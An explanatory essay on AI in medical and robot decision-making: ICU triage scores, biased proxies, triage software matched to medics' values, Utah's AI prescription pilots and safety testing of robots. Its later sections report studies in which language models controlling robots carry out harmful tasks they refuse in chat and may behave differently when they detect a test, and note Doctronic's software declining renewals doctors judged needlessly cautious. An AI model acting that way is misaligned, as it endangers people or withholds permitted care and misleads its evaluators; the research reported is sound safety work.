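A robot removing a kidney tumour can keep to a margin that the patient and surgeon agreed beforehand. No such agreement is possible for the last intensive-care bed, because one patient's gain is another's loss. Software that allocates the bed has to predict how much treatment would help each patient. More data can improve those predictions, but the software also needs a rule for what counts as help, which data cannot supply.

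### One bed, two patients

In a hypothetical case, two patients need the same hospital bed. Treatment would raise patient A's chance of survival from 30% to 60% and patient B's from 20% to 70%. If they survive, A can expect to live another 50 years and B another 12. Treating A would save 0.3 lives on average and treating B would save 0.5, so a hospital that wants to save the most lives gives B the bed. If it counts years of life instead, A gets the bed, because treating A would add 0.3 × 50 = 15 years on average and treating B would add 0.5 × 12 = 6.

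| What the software puts first | Patient A | Patient B | Who gets the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival with treatment | 60% | 70% | B |
| Gain in the chance of survival | 30 points | 50 points | B |
| Risk of death without treatment | 70% | 80% | B |
| Life-years gained | 15 | 6 | A |
| Life-years gained in the next five years | 1.5 | 2.5 | B |

Fairly large errors in the predictions would not change these answers. If A's chance with treatment were 45% instead of 60%, A would still gain 7.5 life-years, which is more than B. But if the hospital decided to count no more than 20 years of anyone's future, the two patients would tie at 6 life-years. Their medical records don't show whether 20 years is the right limit.

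People who count lives argue that each patient has an equal claim to live, and that B's 12 years are all B has left. People who count life-years reply that A would lose far more by dying. Some would also weight the years by quality of life, and any weight below 0.4 on A's years would give the bed back to B. Somebody has to choose that weight, and people with disabilities often rate their own quality of life higher than outsiders do.

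Health services already use rules like these. Since 2018 Britain has offered many donated livers according to a score that compares a patient's expected survival over five years with and without a transplant. Any years a young patient might live beyond those five therefore add nothing to the score.

### How well severity scores predicted death

During the COVID-19 pandemic, American hospitals prepared plans for running out of intensive-care beds. According to Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, all the plans abandoned first come, first served and gave priority to the patients most likely to survive. To estimate survival, the plans used the SOFA score, which gives 0 to 4 points for the failure of each of six organ systems. A European working group had developed the score in 1994 to describe how ill patients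 with sepsis were, according to *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*. A survey of 26 ventilator allocation policies found that 20 used the score.

Miller and colleagues applied three such plans to the records of 95,549 patients treated in American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The table gives the results for Pennsylvania's plan.

| Priority | SOFA score | Share of White patients' stays | Deaths, White patients | Deaths, Black patients |
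|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 0–5 | 68.0% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6–8 | 19.8% | 12.4% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 9–11 | 8.2% | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| 4 (lowest) | 12 or more | 3.9% | 50.1% | 47.7% |

The score separates large groups well, since patients in the lowest tier died more than ten times as often as those in the highest, but it is much less informative about an individual. About half the patients in the lowest tier survived with ordinary care, though under the plan they might not have got a bed in a shortage. Two-thirds of patients fell into the top tier, so a hospital with very few beds would have needed another way to choose among them.

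Black patients in the top tier died less often than White patients in the same tier, so the score underestimated their chances of survival. One likely reason is creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors use to measure kidney function. Its average level is higher in Black patients than in White patients whose kidneys work equally well. Two of the plans also lowered the priority of people with serious chronic illness to account for longer-term survival, which moved Black patients down more often than White patients.

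Studies of COVID-19 patients differ on how well SOFA predicted death. They mostly report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a worse score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* found an AUC of 0.883 among 320 patients with severe breathing difficulty at an American hospital. *Predictive Value of SOFA and qSOFA for In-Hospital Mortality in COVID-19 Patients* found 0.800 among 133 patients in Romania, and *The Clinical Implementation of NEWS, SOFA, and CALL Scores* found 0.72 for severe or critical cases.

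The lowest figure, 0.57, comes from *Serial SOFA‐score trends in ICU‐admitted COVID‐19 patients as predictor of 28‐day mortality*. All the patients in that study needed a machine to help them breathe. This result may be the most relevant, because triage involves choosing among people who are all very ill, and it is harder to distinguish between them with a score than to separate mild cases from grave ones. The average score over a patient's whole stay did better, at 0.77, but it can be calculated only once the patient has been in intensive care. It could help a hospital decide whether to continue treatment, which is a harsher decision than whom to admit.

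*SOFA score performs worse than age* found that age predicted COVID-19 deaths better than SOFA did. A triage program that chose the most accurate predictor would therefore tend to give older people lower priority. A hospital might have good reasons to avoid that, even if its predictions became less accurate.

SOFA also doesn't measure how much difference the bed makes, which is what matters in the invented case. Someone with a 90% chance of surviving on an ordinary ward and a 95% chance in intensive care would outrank both A and B on likely survival, although the bed would help them least. The plans limit this problem by scoring only patients who would normally qualify for intensive care, but they still rank those patients by prognosis rather than benefit.

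### When cost stood in for need

Software can also predict the wrong target accurately. The standard example is commercial software that American health systems used to select patients for extra help with complicated illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. At a score high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

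An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem, because the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The developers had made the moral decision, perhaps without noticing, when they chose cost to represent need. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the disparity by 84%. SOFA has a different problem. It is used to predict death in hospital, which a triage plan has good reason to consider, but its predictions are often poor.

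### MedEthEx and the patient who refuses

Most treatment decisions involve no competing patient, and the obvious authority on what counts as benefit is the person being treated. When a patient refused treatment, MedEthEx, the Andersons' program for advising health workers, recommended either accepting the refusal or trying once more to change the patient's mind.

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the principle that MedEthEx learned from ethicists' verdicts. A health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment only if the decision is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either do the patient some harm or deprive them of a large benefit. If a man refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons and understands the consequences, his decision is fully autonomous, so the nurse should accept his refusal. If he refused because he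 wrongly believed the drug had killed his brother, she should talk to him again.

This gives the patient's choice more protection than the Andersons' later principle for care robots, under which enough harm overrides any refusal. The difference is easier to accept because the nurse may only reopen the conversation, so a mistake annoys the patient for a few minutes. The nurse also has to make the hardest judgement herself. She must tell MedEthEx how autonomous the refusal is, although a frightened patient and a determined one can use the same words.

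In van Rysewyk and Pontier's *Machine Medical Ethics*, Gary Comstock and Joshua Lucas argue that a machine doesn't need a list of duties. They propose a form of utilitarianism that looks for an outcome with enough happiness, and show that it can reach the Andersons' verdict in the medical case the Andersons studied. If they are right, reaching that verdict is weak evidence for either theory. The choice between theories would matter for the last bed, because a utilitarian has to weigh A's 50 years against B's 12, while a list of duties to one patient doesn't address who should get it.

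A team in Munich later built a program for a wider range of dilemmas in hospitals. Meier, Hein and colleagues note in *METHAD* that hospitals already use AI for several tasks but have not handed ethical decisions over to it. Like MedEthEx, their program only gives advice.

### Software matched to a medic's priorities

DARPA's In the Moment programme has instead tested giving the software the priorities of the person who would otherwise decide. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) describes the aim as building algorithms that people trust to decide independently in difficult situations such as battlefield triage, where there is often no right answer. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines this trust as a person's willingness to delegate such decisions to an algorithm.

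Researchers first had to decide which priorities to measure. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) drew on earlier studies and interviews with triage experts to create test scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", meaning how far a patient's conduct should count for or against them. Later trials used other lists of attributes. The American list appears in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, and the British list appears in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory.

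| Attribute | What it measures | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | Whether the medic puts a victim before the attacker who caused the injuries | US and British |
| Affiliation focus | Whether the medic favours patients from their own unit or a similar background | US and British |
| Personal safety | How much weight the medic gives to their own safety | US |
| Search or stay | Whether the medic looks for more casualties or stays with the present ones | US |
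| Quality of life | How much the patient's likely quality of life counts | British |
| Quantity of life | How much the length of life ahead counts | British |

*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by the contractor Kitware, explains how the company's software copies a medic's decision-making. A language model rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute, for instance how much "treat the victim first" reflects a focus on merit. A simple formula, rather than the language model, then selects the option whose ratings are closest to the medic's. A reviewer can read the reasons the model generated for its ratings.

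In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop him both need treatment, and the thief is more seriously injured. The unadjusted software prioritizes the thief because his injuries are worse. When the researchers set its value for moral desert to high, it prioritizes the other person and cites that person's greater "moral merit".

For the American trials, McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people, including 52 combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and an Army division in Hawaii. They report results for 64 of them. Each participant answered triage questions that measured the four attributes, then saw decisions by several software decision-makers and rated how much they trusted each one. Some decision-makers closely matched the participant's priorities, others differed widely from them, and one was an unadjusted baseline. The alignment score measured how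 closely a decision-maker's choices matched the participant's answers.

Closer alignment was weakly correlated with greater trust. The correlation was 0.22 when the software matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the differences in trust. Alignment had a clearer effect on delegation. When participants who were willing to delegate had to choose between the aligned software and the baseline, they chose the aligned software 85% of the time.

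The 85% figure compares two programs, so it does not mean that medics would hand over 85% of their triage decisions. Kitware's accounts of it differ. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a target of raising the preference for aligned over baseline software from 60% to 85%, whereas *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as the proportion of human decisions that people delegate to AI. The American result fits only the first description.

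The medics' written answers also predicted some of what they did in a virtual-reality emergency, including the order they treated patients in and whom they evacuated. This suggests that the questions capture part of how medics actually work, at least in simulations.

The British trials took place in October 2025 at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Participants worked through scenarios on a desktop and then in virtual reality, reviewed the decisions of a lead "medic" and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Withholding this was a good way to separate the effect of shared priorities from people's feelings about machines. But the participants therefore never agreed to delegate to a machine, and some might have refused had they known. Dstl's March 2026 announcement of the trials gave no numerical results.

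### Whether a medic's trust is the right test

There is a reasonable case for matching software to a medic's priorities. A casualty's treatment already depends on the priorities of whichever medic arrives, so if there is no right answer, software that decides as she would is no worse in that respect. It could also help a less experienced colleague treat more people. The medic would know roughly what she was authorising, unlike a doctor who accepts a program with unknown priorities.

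A medic's trust in triage software can increase for bad reasons. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which medics treat the wounded. A medic who puts her own unit first when an enemy soldier is worse hurt breaks that rule, and software that copies her accurately will break it too. She may trust the software more because it also favors her unit. In the thief example, the adjustment based the decision on merit instead of medical need, and a medic who strongly disapproves of thieves might well call that an improvement.

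A medic's willingness to delegate therefore shows that she would probably use the software, which can save lives only if medics use it. It is weaker evidence about whether the delegation is right. To judge that, researchers would also have to ask potential patients, who don't know in advance whether they will be the victim, the attacker or a stranger from another unit. Misselhorn's moral avatar for care robots copies the values of the person receiving care, whereas In the Moment copies those of the medic giving it, and patients have no say in which medic's priorities the software follows.

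An army could let the software follow each medic's profile on whether to search for more casualties, where experienced medics reasonably differ, but require every profile to put the most urgent case first. According to Kitware, phase two of the programme, which began in April 2025, has moved on to cybersecurity and to delegation with people outside the loop. The slides by McVay and colleagues list support for a "patient advocate" as a possible medical use. The software would bring a patient's way of life and treatment priorities into medical decisions.

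### Predicting what a silent patient would choose

A patient advocate matters most when the patient is unconscious and has left no instructions. Doctors then usually ask a relative for a *substituted judgement*, meaning the choice the patient would have made. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 studies of these judgements in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006). In most of the studies, patients answered questions about imaginary illnesses and their relatives tried to guess the answers. The relatives were right only 68% of the time.

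The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor* in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want in various conditions, and record facts such as their age, sex and religion. When a patient could not speak, the software would use the answers of similar people to estimate what the patient would most probably want. Rid and Wendler suggested it as an aid to relatives and doctors. They hoped it would also relieve the doubt that many relatives suffer for months or years afterwards about whether they chose correctly.

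Accuracy alone is a poor way to compare such a program with a patient's relatives. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients would want a certain treatment and 20 would refuse it. A program that always answers "treat" is right 80% of the time, but it is wrong about every patient who would refuse. Relatives who recognise 15 of the 20 refusals and 60 of the 80 patients who want treatment are right only 75% of the time. Whether the relatives did worse depends on whether withholding treatment from 20 people who wanted it is worse than imposing it on 15 more who did not, which again depends on what counts as benefit.

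Critics make the more basic objection that even if most Catholic women over 70 would refuse a treatment, this patient may have spent her life disagreeing with them. Respecting her autonomy seems to require some attention to her own reasons. One reply is that a patient who can no longer decide is better off with an accurate guess than an inaccurate one, whatever it is based on. This is convincing if she cared about getting the treatment she wanted, but less so if she wanted her husband to decide. Many people want their spouse to decide, even knowing that the spouse may guess wrong.

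Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tried to answer the objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They proposed training a language model, with the patient's permission, on personal material such as her emails, social media posts and earlier treatment decisions. Such a model might draw on years of writing about her horror of dependence, or on messages showing that she changed her mind after watching a friend recover from a stroke. Rid and Wendler co-wrote the paper, so the two proposals belong to the same line of work.

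A language model built from a patient's own writing could misjudge which treatment she would want. People write to impress, to console or to win an argument, and someone who jokes online that she would rather die than use a wheelchair may not mean it. The writing also dates from before her illness, and people often adapt to conditions they once dreaded, so even a perfect copy of her earlier opinions could be wrong about what she would want now. Another problem is that the model can produce a fluent reason for whichever answer it gives, which might persuade a tired family more than it should.

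In 2024 the personalised version was only a proposal. Researchers could test it on healthy volunteers by training a model on each person's writing, asking the volunteer and a relative about the same imagined illnesses, and counting separately the treatments wrongly given and wrongly withheld. A harder test would follow people who later become ill, recover, and can report whether they agree with the prediction. That test would exclude patients who die or never regain the ability to speak, for whom doctors would most want the predictor.

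### Prescriptions that software renews

The medical decisions people have begun to hand over are much more modest. In January 2026 Utah announced a programme in which an AI service called Doctronic renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days for people with chronic conditions. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) calls it the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. Doctronic may not start a new medicine or change a dose. It can renew about 190 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control but not injections or controlled substances.

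Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how Doctronic's software renews prescriptions. A patient confirms that she is in Utah, chooses her medicine, answers some questions and pays $4. Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The software then works alone and calls a clinician when its own rules require it.

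Renewing a prescription involves less judgement about benefit than allocating a bed, because a doctor and a patient have already decided that the drug is worth taking. The software mainly has to predict whether the drug is still safe. But Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) points out that a renewal may also require someone to notice a new side effect, an overdue blood test or a change in the patient's condition. The patient's aims can change too. A woman of 85 who agreed at 70 to take a tablet to prevent a heart attack may now care more about the dizziness it causes, and a questionnaire will reveal this only if it includes a relevant question.

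Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The company also reports a figure of 97%, counting a recommendation as correct if either the first doctor or a second one approved it. The second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the extra review could only raise the agreement rate. The doctors also relied on the information the software had collected, so they could easily miss anything it had failed to ask about.

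In the other 28% of cases the software declined to renew and passed the request on. Doctors thought it was too cautious in 31% of these. One of Doctronic's founders said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would help patients who run out of tablets needlessly, but it would probably also let through more renewals that a doctor should have stopped. Deciding how many more of these renewals to accept so that fewer patients run out is a decision about welfare, though it may look like routine maintenance.

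About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefit (*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). In May, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors reviewing the software's work. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to figures that local journalists obtained and Nonalgorithmic relayed.

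Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* for the Associated Press, reports that Utah's medical licensing board first heard of the pilot from the news and in the spring asked the state to stop it. None of the five AI specialists who oversaw the programme was a doctor. Utah kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list and set up a working group with the board.

In October Utah went further with three new agreements, described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI will also refill existing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will draw up exercise plans for pelvic-floor disorders. The third company, Nolla Health, lets software choose a medicine for the first time, from eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) explains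 that patients scan their faces with an app, which scores the acne from clear to severe, considers the score alongside their medical history and sends a prescription to a pharmacy. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are sent, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after they are sent, and then checks at least 10% each month.

Acne treatment is a sensible place to start delegating choices to a machine. The usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient who dislikes the result can stop using the cream. A score for visible acne is still only a proxy for what bothers her. One teenager with a few spots may hardly leave the house, while another with many doesn't mind them. But a mistake about this does little harm and she can correct it herself, unlike a patient who has lost the last intensive-care bed.

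On 24 November 2026 Utah published a draft law for systems like these, summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft sorts medical AI into systems that assist a clinician, systems that act under an approved protocol before a clinician reviews the result, and systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe "without meaningful review". Checking only a sample, or checking after the result has reached the patient, does not count as meaningful review. The later phases of the Doctronic and Nolla pilots rely on these kinds of checking, so under the draft both companies could continue only with a temporary agreement from the state, which could not protect them from a malpractice claim.

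## Testing a robot's moral decisions before use

In the later phases of Utah's pilots, doctors check only a sample of prescriptions after patients have received them, so a patient may already be taking the wrong drug when a doctor finds the mistake. Developers can catch some mistakes earlier by comparing a machine's answers with those of experts, checking its rules for contradictions, giving it bad instructions to see what it does, and trying it out in realistic conditions. Comparing answers and checking rules cost little and endanger nobody, so it makes sense to start there, although neither shows how the robot will behave.

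### Comparing its answers with ethicists' answers

In what Anderson and Anderson call an Ethical Turing Test, an ethicist and a machine consider the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by its answers, which avoids arguing about what intelligence is, and the Andersons judge a machine's ethics the same way. They ran such a test on the principles that *GenEth* learned and report that it verified them.

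A principle learned from a set of training cases always fits those cases, so if other ethicists agree with the machine on them, that mainly shows that they agree with the ethicist who trained it. Counting matches also gives every mismatch the same weight, whether the machine reminded someone an hour too early or left them in pain.

The Andersons call the software's answers to untested cases "provisional", and their example about cars shows why. The software has to learn when a car should take control from its driver. In the first four cases, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, drifts between lanes for no reason, speeds towards a hospital, or brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind. The ethicist wants the car to take over from the drifting driver and the one braking for the hay. The software in effect learns from these verdicts to take over if doing so would be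 at least 1 point better at keeping the car in its lane or preventing a collision.

This principle is right about all four cases, but it fails when a person is standing in the road and the driver has not begun to brake. The Andersons score taking over as 2 points better at preventing imminent harm to people, 2 points worse for the driver's autonomy, and equal on everything else. These scores meet neither condition for taking over, so the car would leave the driver in control. The Andersons include this case later in the training set, which corrects the mistake, but only because someone thought of the case. The car would also have made the right choice if they had scored hitting a person as a collision. Testing a robot with scores that people supply cannot show whether it would work them out correctly from its cameras.

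According to Nallur, researchers have no agreed way to validate an ethical machine objectively, and many consider a machine successful if it resolves a well-known dilemma in a particular way. Public approval is even weaker evidence. PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* describes a survey in which 286 American adults compared ten pairs of explanations of why an action was right or wrong. In each pair, the language model GPT-4 wrote one explanation and a person who was not an ethics expert wrote the other. We cannot infer from a model's good explanation of why theft is wrong that a robot using the same model would refuse to steal.

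### Writing the rules down and checking them

A developer can also write a robot's rules in a precise language and use software to search for situations in which those rules go wrong. The best-developed method uses SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, demonstrate it on a version of the Tiago robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook and calls for help in an emergency.

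Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users first agree on a principle, such as respect for autonomy. They then choose a proxy for it that the robot can detect, such as whether the person agrees to a call for help. Finally, they write a rule with a trigger, a response and usually a time limit, and add exceptions that begin with "unless". For example, the robot must announce a meal within ten minutes of mealtime unless the user is busy, in which case it gives a reminder later.

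Two of the robot's other rules are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When someone is lying on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless she does not agree, in which case do not call for four minutes.

Each rule looks reasonable, but the robot cannot always follow them all. Suppose a woman falls at noon and tells the robot not to call anyone. The second rule forbids a call until 12:04. If the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01, the first rule requires a call by 12:03. A model checker, software that works through the possible sequences of events in a model, finds such conflicts by comparing the rules in pairs.

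A second tool checks the whole set of rules and finds a worse problem. An unconscious person cannot agree to a call for help, so the robot would treat her silence as a refusal and not make the call. The tool can detect this only because people have also specified what the robot must remain able to do, including calling for help when someone does not respond.

Calinescu and colleagues repair the rule by shortening the ban on calling to one minute and applying it only if the person is responsive. This solves both problems because the robot now has at least a minute in which it may call, whenever the alarm sounds. But if a woman slips, feels fine and refuses a call, the robot must respect her refusal for only one minute, even when there is no fire. The designers could instead have let a smoke alarm override her refusal and kept the four-minute ban for ordinary falls. Choosing between these repairs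 is a moral decision, even though software can find the conflict.

The repair also means the robot must now ask "Are you okay?" and recognise an answer. A formal check treats "responsive" as either true or false. It does not test whether the robot can hear a weak voice over the television, or whether a woman who has just hit her head is thinking clearly enough to refuse.

Another check compares the rules with the robot's design. In one example, the design let the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The checking software produced a sequence of events in which the person fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot called for help only after five minutes, one minute too late. Engineers can act on a specific failure like this before building the robot.

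Researchers have recently worked on ways to express exceptions and repair conflicts in robots' rules. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a robot that opens the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, unless she is also highly distressed. Earlier versions translated "unless" as "or", which becomes ambiguous with two exceptions. If she is undressed but calm, one way of combining the exceptions allows the robot to leave the curtains closed, while another counts that as breaking the rule. The new version checks the exceptions in order, so the robot keeps the curtains closed if she is undressed and opens them if she is also highly distressed. Calinescu and colleagues also cite a 2025 tool that uses a language model to help people understand and fix problems in their rules.

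*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) is about enforcing SLEEC rules while a system is running. If the enforcement software is separate from the rest of the robot's program, carers can change a rule when the user changes her mind, without retraining the robot. The robot still has to know how long her consent lasts. It updates its picture of the room several times a second, but her permission for it to call her daughter might last for weeks and then end after a quarrel.

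Formal checking is most useful for robots with few possible actions, such as reminding, waiting and calling. It can prove that a design always follows its rules in the situations its model covers. Nallur objects that several plans may be acceptable in a changing environment, where the model assumes only one.

### Testing robots that language models control

A language model can respond to instructions that no programmer listed, so developers also need to test its behaviour. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues gave four chatbots from December 2023 a list of tasks for an imaginary robot that could see, speak, make phone calls and move objects. In one run the chatbots rated only how difficult each task was, and in another they also rated whether it was acceptable.

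| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable, out of 31 | Harmful tasks rated feasible when asked only about difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat, using Llama 2 | 10 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5 | 8 | 17 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| Copilot, using GPT-4 | 1 | 4 |

The only harmful task that all four chatbots accepted was taking away people's mobility aids without their permission. Doing this could leave a wheelchair user stranded, but the instruction can sound like a request to tidy up. The chatbots were better at recognising crimes by name than by description. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

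The wording of the test also mattered. About a fifth of all ratings were wrong when the chatbots considered only difficulty, compared with about an eighth when they also considered acceptability. A robot's owner will seldom ask whether an instruction is acceptable before giving it, so a test that includes this question may make the robot look safer than it is.

In separate tests, Azeem and colleagues measured how two older models completed sentences about people. In GPT-3.5's completions, a robot's face showed pity when it saw a blind person, and the robot almost always asked a person without a disability to cook dinner. Mistral 7B assigned a probability of at least 70% to rating Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people as high security risks.

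No robot moved in these experiments, and each chatbot rated each task only once under each prompt. The researchers still call a system unsafe if it approves even one harmful task, just as an aircraft part that fails in its first few tests should not be flown. This is a sensible standard for keeping a robot out of use, but it does not estimate how often the robot would do harm.

By 2026, researchers were testing much newer models on actual robot arms. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave five tasks to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, first in text and then through a simulated robot. The tasks were stabbing a doll, heating a can of compressed air on a burner, putting a screwdriver into a toaster, putting a lithium power bank into water, and mixing bleach with ammonia.

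| What the model had to do | Share of harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|
| Give a user written instructions | 73% |
| Write a plan after learning that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Write a program that moves the robot | 25% |
| Move the robot's grippers, using camera images | 19% |
| Move the grippers, using images and a list of the objects | 18% |
| Set the angles of the robot's joints, using camera images | 19% |

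Missing information about the objects on the table does not explain the drop in refusals. When the objects were listed, the models refused to put the power bank into water in 68 of 70 written plans, but never refused when they controlled the grippers. On the real robot, Claude Fable 5.1 read the bleach and ammonia labels in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to pour in 18 of those 21. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

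The models also rarely refused a task after starting it. Only 12 of 214 refusals on the real robot came partway through a task, and in 11 of these the danger had been visible in the first image. Developers should therefore also test how the robot responds to dangers that appear after a task has started, such as a resident reaching across the stove while the robot is cooking.

Some refusals were weak evidence of safety. Of the 69 refusals to stab the doll that came before any movement, 35 were because the doll might be a real baby. A better camera could remove that doubt and make the robot more willing to stab it. Stabbing a doll is also not violent in itself, so the tasks with the power bank and the gas can are more convincing evidence of danger. Sun and colleagues used only one wording for each task and had another language model label the simulated results. They add that models may refuse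 more often when they detect a test, in which case refusal rates outside tests would be even lower.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on 270 harmful instructions in simulated patient rooms. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases. The median rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A care home that chose an open-weight model to keep its residents' data in the building might therefore be accepting a less safe robot. GPT-5.4 scored each response and planned action against the American Medical Association's ethics, without accounting for how serious the harm would be.

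*SayDo* (2026) points out that most safety tests for robots put the danger in the instruction, while others put it in the scene but ask the model only to recognise it. A robot deciding whether to move a walking frame in a corridor has to notice any danger in the scene and act on what it notices, so a test would need to cover both. Moving the frame may be helpful if a visitor left it there, but cruel if its owner is sitting beside it and needs it to reach the toilet.

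### Trials in an operating theatre, a home and a war

Simulation predicted much of what happened on the real robot. Sun and colleagues tested six models in both settings. The models refused 19% of gripper tasks in simulation and 18% on the real robot, but with joint control, refusals rose from 31% in simulation to 41% on the real robot. One reason was that GPT-6 Astra refused half of its real-robot toaster trials because it could not verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool. No model controlling the simulated arm had raised this concern.

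Surgical robots are easier to test in realistic trials than weapons or care robots. A team can test the robot in simulation, then on removed tissue, then on living animals and finally on a few patients, with a surgeon ready to take over. Cameras record each movement and surgeons can check the result, but the trials may still not include rare cases.

A developer can test a care robot in a home by asking volunteers to refuse harmless tablets, but volunteers don't have the concerns a real resident may have, such as pain, unpleasant side effects or wanting to hide the refusal from a daughter. Tests with real residents provide better evidence, as long as someone finds out when the robot treats them badly. Recording everything would reveal more mistakes but intrude further on residents, so regular interviews and visits would often be a better way to look for mistakes.

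Weapons are the hardest of these robots to test realistically. An army can use dummies on a firing range and must carry out a legal review of a new weapon, but it cannot ask people to surrender to a live one. The enemy will also learn how the weapon identifies targets and change its behaviour, which makes earlier trials less relevant. After an attack, the army may not control the ground or be able to identify the dead. If it records everyone the weapon killed as a combatant, its figures will show no errors even if some of the dead were civilians.

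### How many trials without a failure are enough

To claim with 95% confidence that a robot makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a serious error. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of completing *n* trials without a serious error would be 0.999ⁿ. That chance is still 37% after 1,000 trials, so a clean record of that length would prove little. It first falls below 5% at 2,995 trials.

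Dividing 3 by the claimed error rate gives roughly the number of error-free trials needed, so a claim of fewer than 1 serious error in 10,000 cases would need about 30,000. For a claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000, the developer needs 3,000 trials if no serious error occurs and about 4,740 in total if one does. A robot that meets this standard can still fail the 3,000-trial test. If it makes an error in 1 of 2,000 cases, it has about a 78% chance of making at least one during the test.

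Present trials are much smaller. SRT-H handled eight gallbladders without failure, which shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 31%. Even if Doctronic's doctors had found no serious error in the first 250 requests for a group of medicines, they could have claimed with the same confidence only that the serious error rate was below about 1 in 84.

The calculation also assumes that someone notices every serious error. If observers miss some, the developer needs more trials to support the same claim.

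| Share of serious errors that someone notices | Trials needed with no error noticed |
|---|---|
| All | About 3,000 |
| Half | About 6,000 |
| One in ten | About 30,000 |
| None | No number is enough |

Surgery can be close to the top row when someone inspects the stitches, while a distant strike that nobody investigates belongs in the bottom row. Care robots could be almost anywhere in between, depending on whether the error is missing an insulin dose or revealing something told in confidence. A developer can estimate the share of errors noticed by having independent reviewers fully examine a random sample of cases, including those that nobody complained about.

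The trials must also resemble the cases the robot will meet. Developers can learn little about how a robot would treat a frightened man at night from 3,000 reminders to cheerful volunteers. A low average error rate can also hide serious harm to a small group. If 2% of residents cannot speak and the robot makes a serious error in 5% of their cases, those errors occur in only 1 in 1,000 cases overall. To support the same claim for residents who cannot speak, developers would need about 3,000 trials with that group alone.

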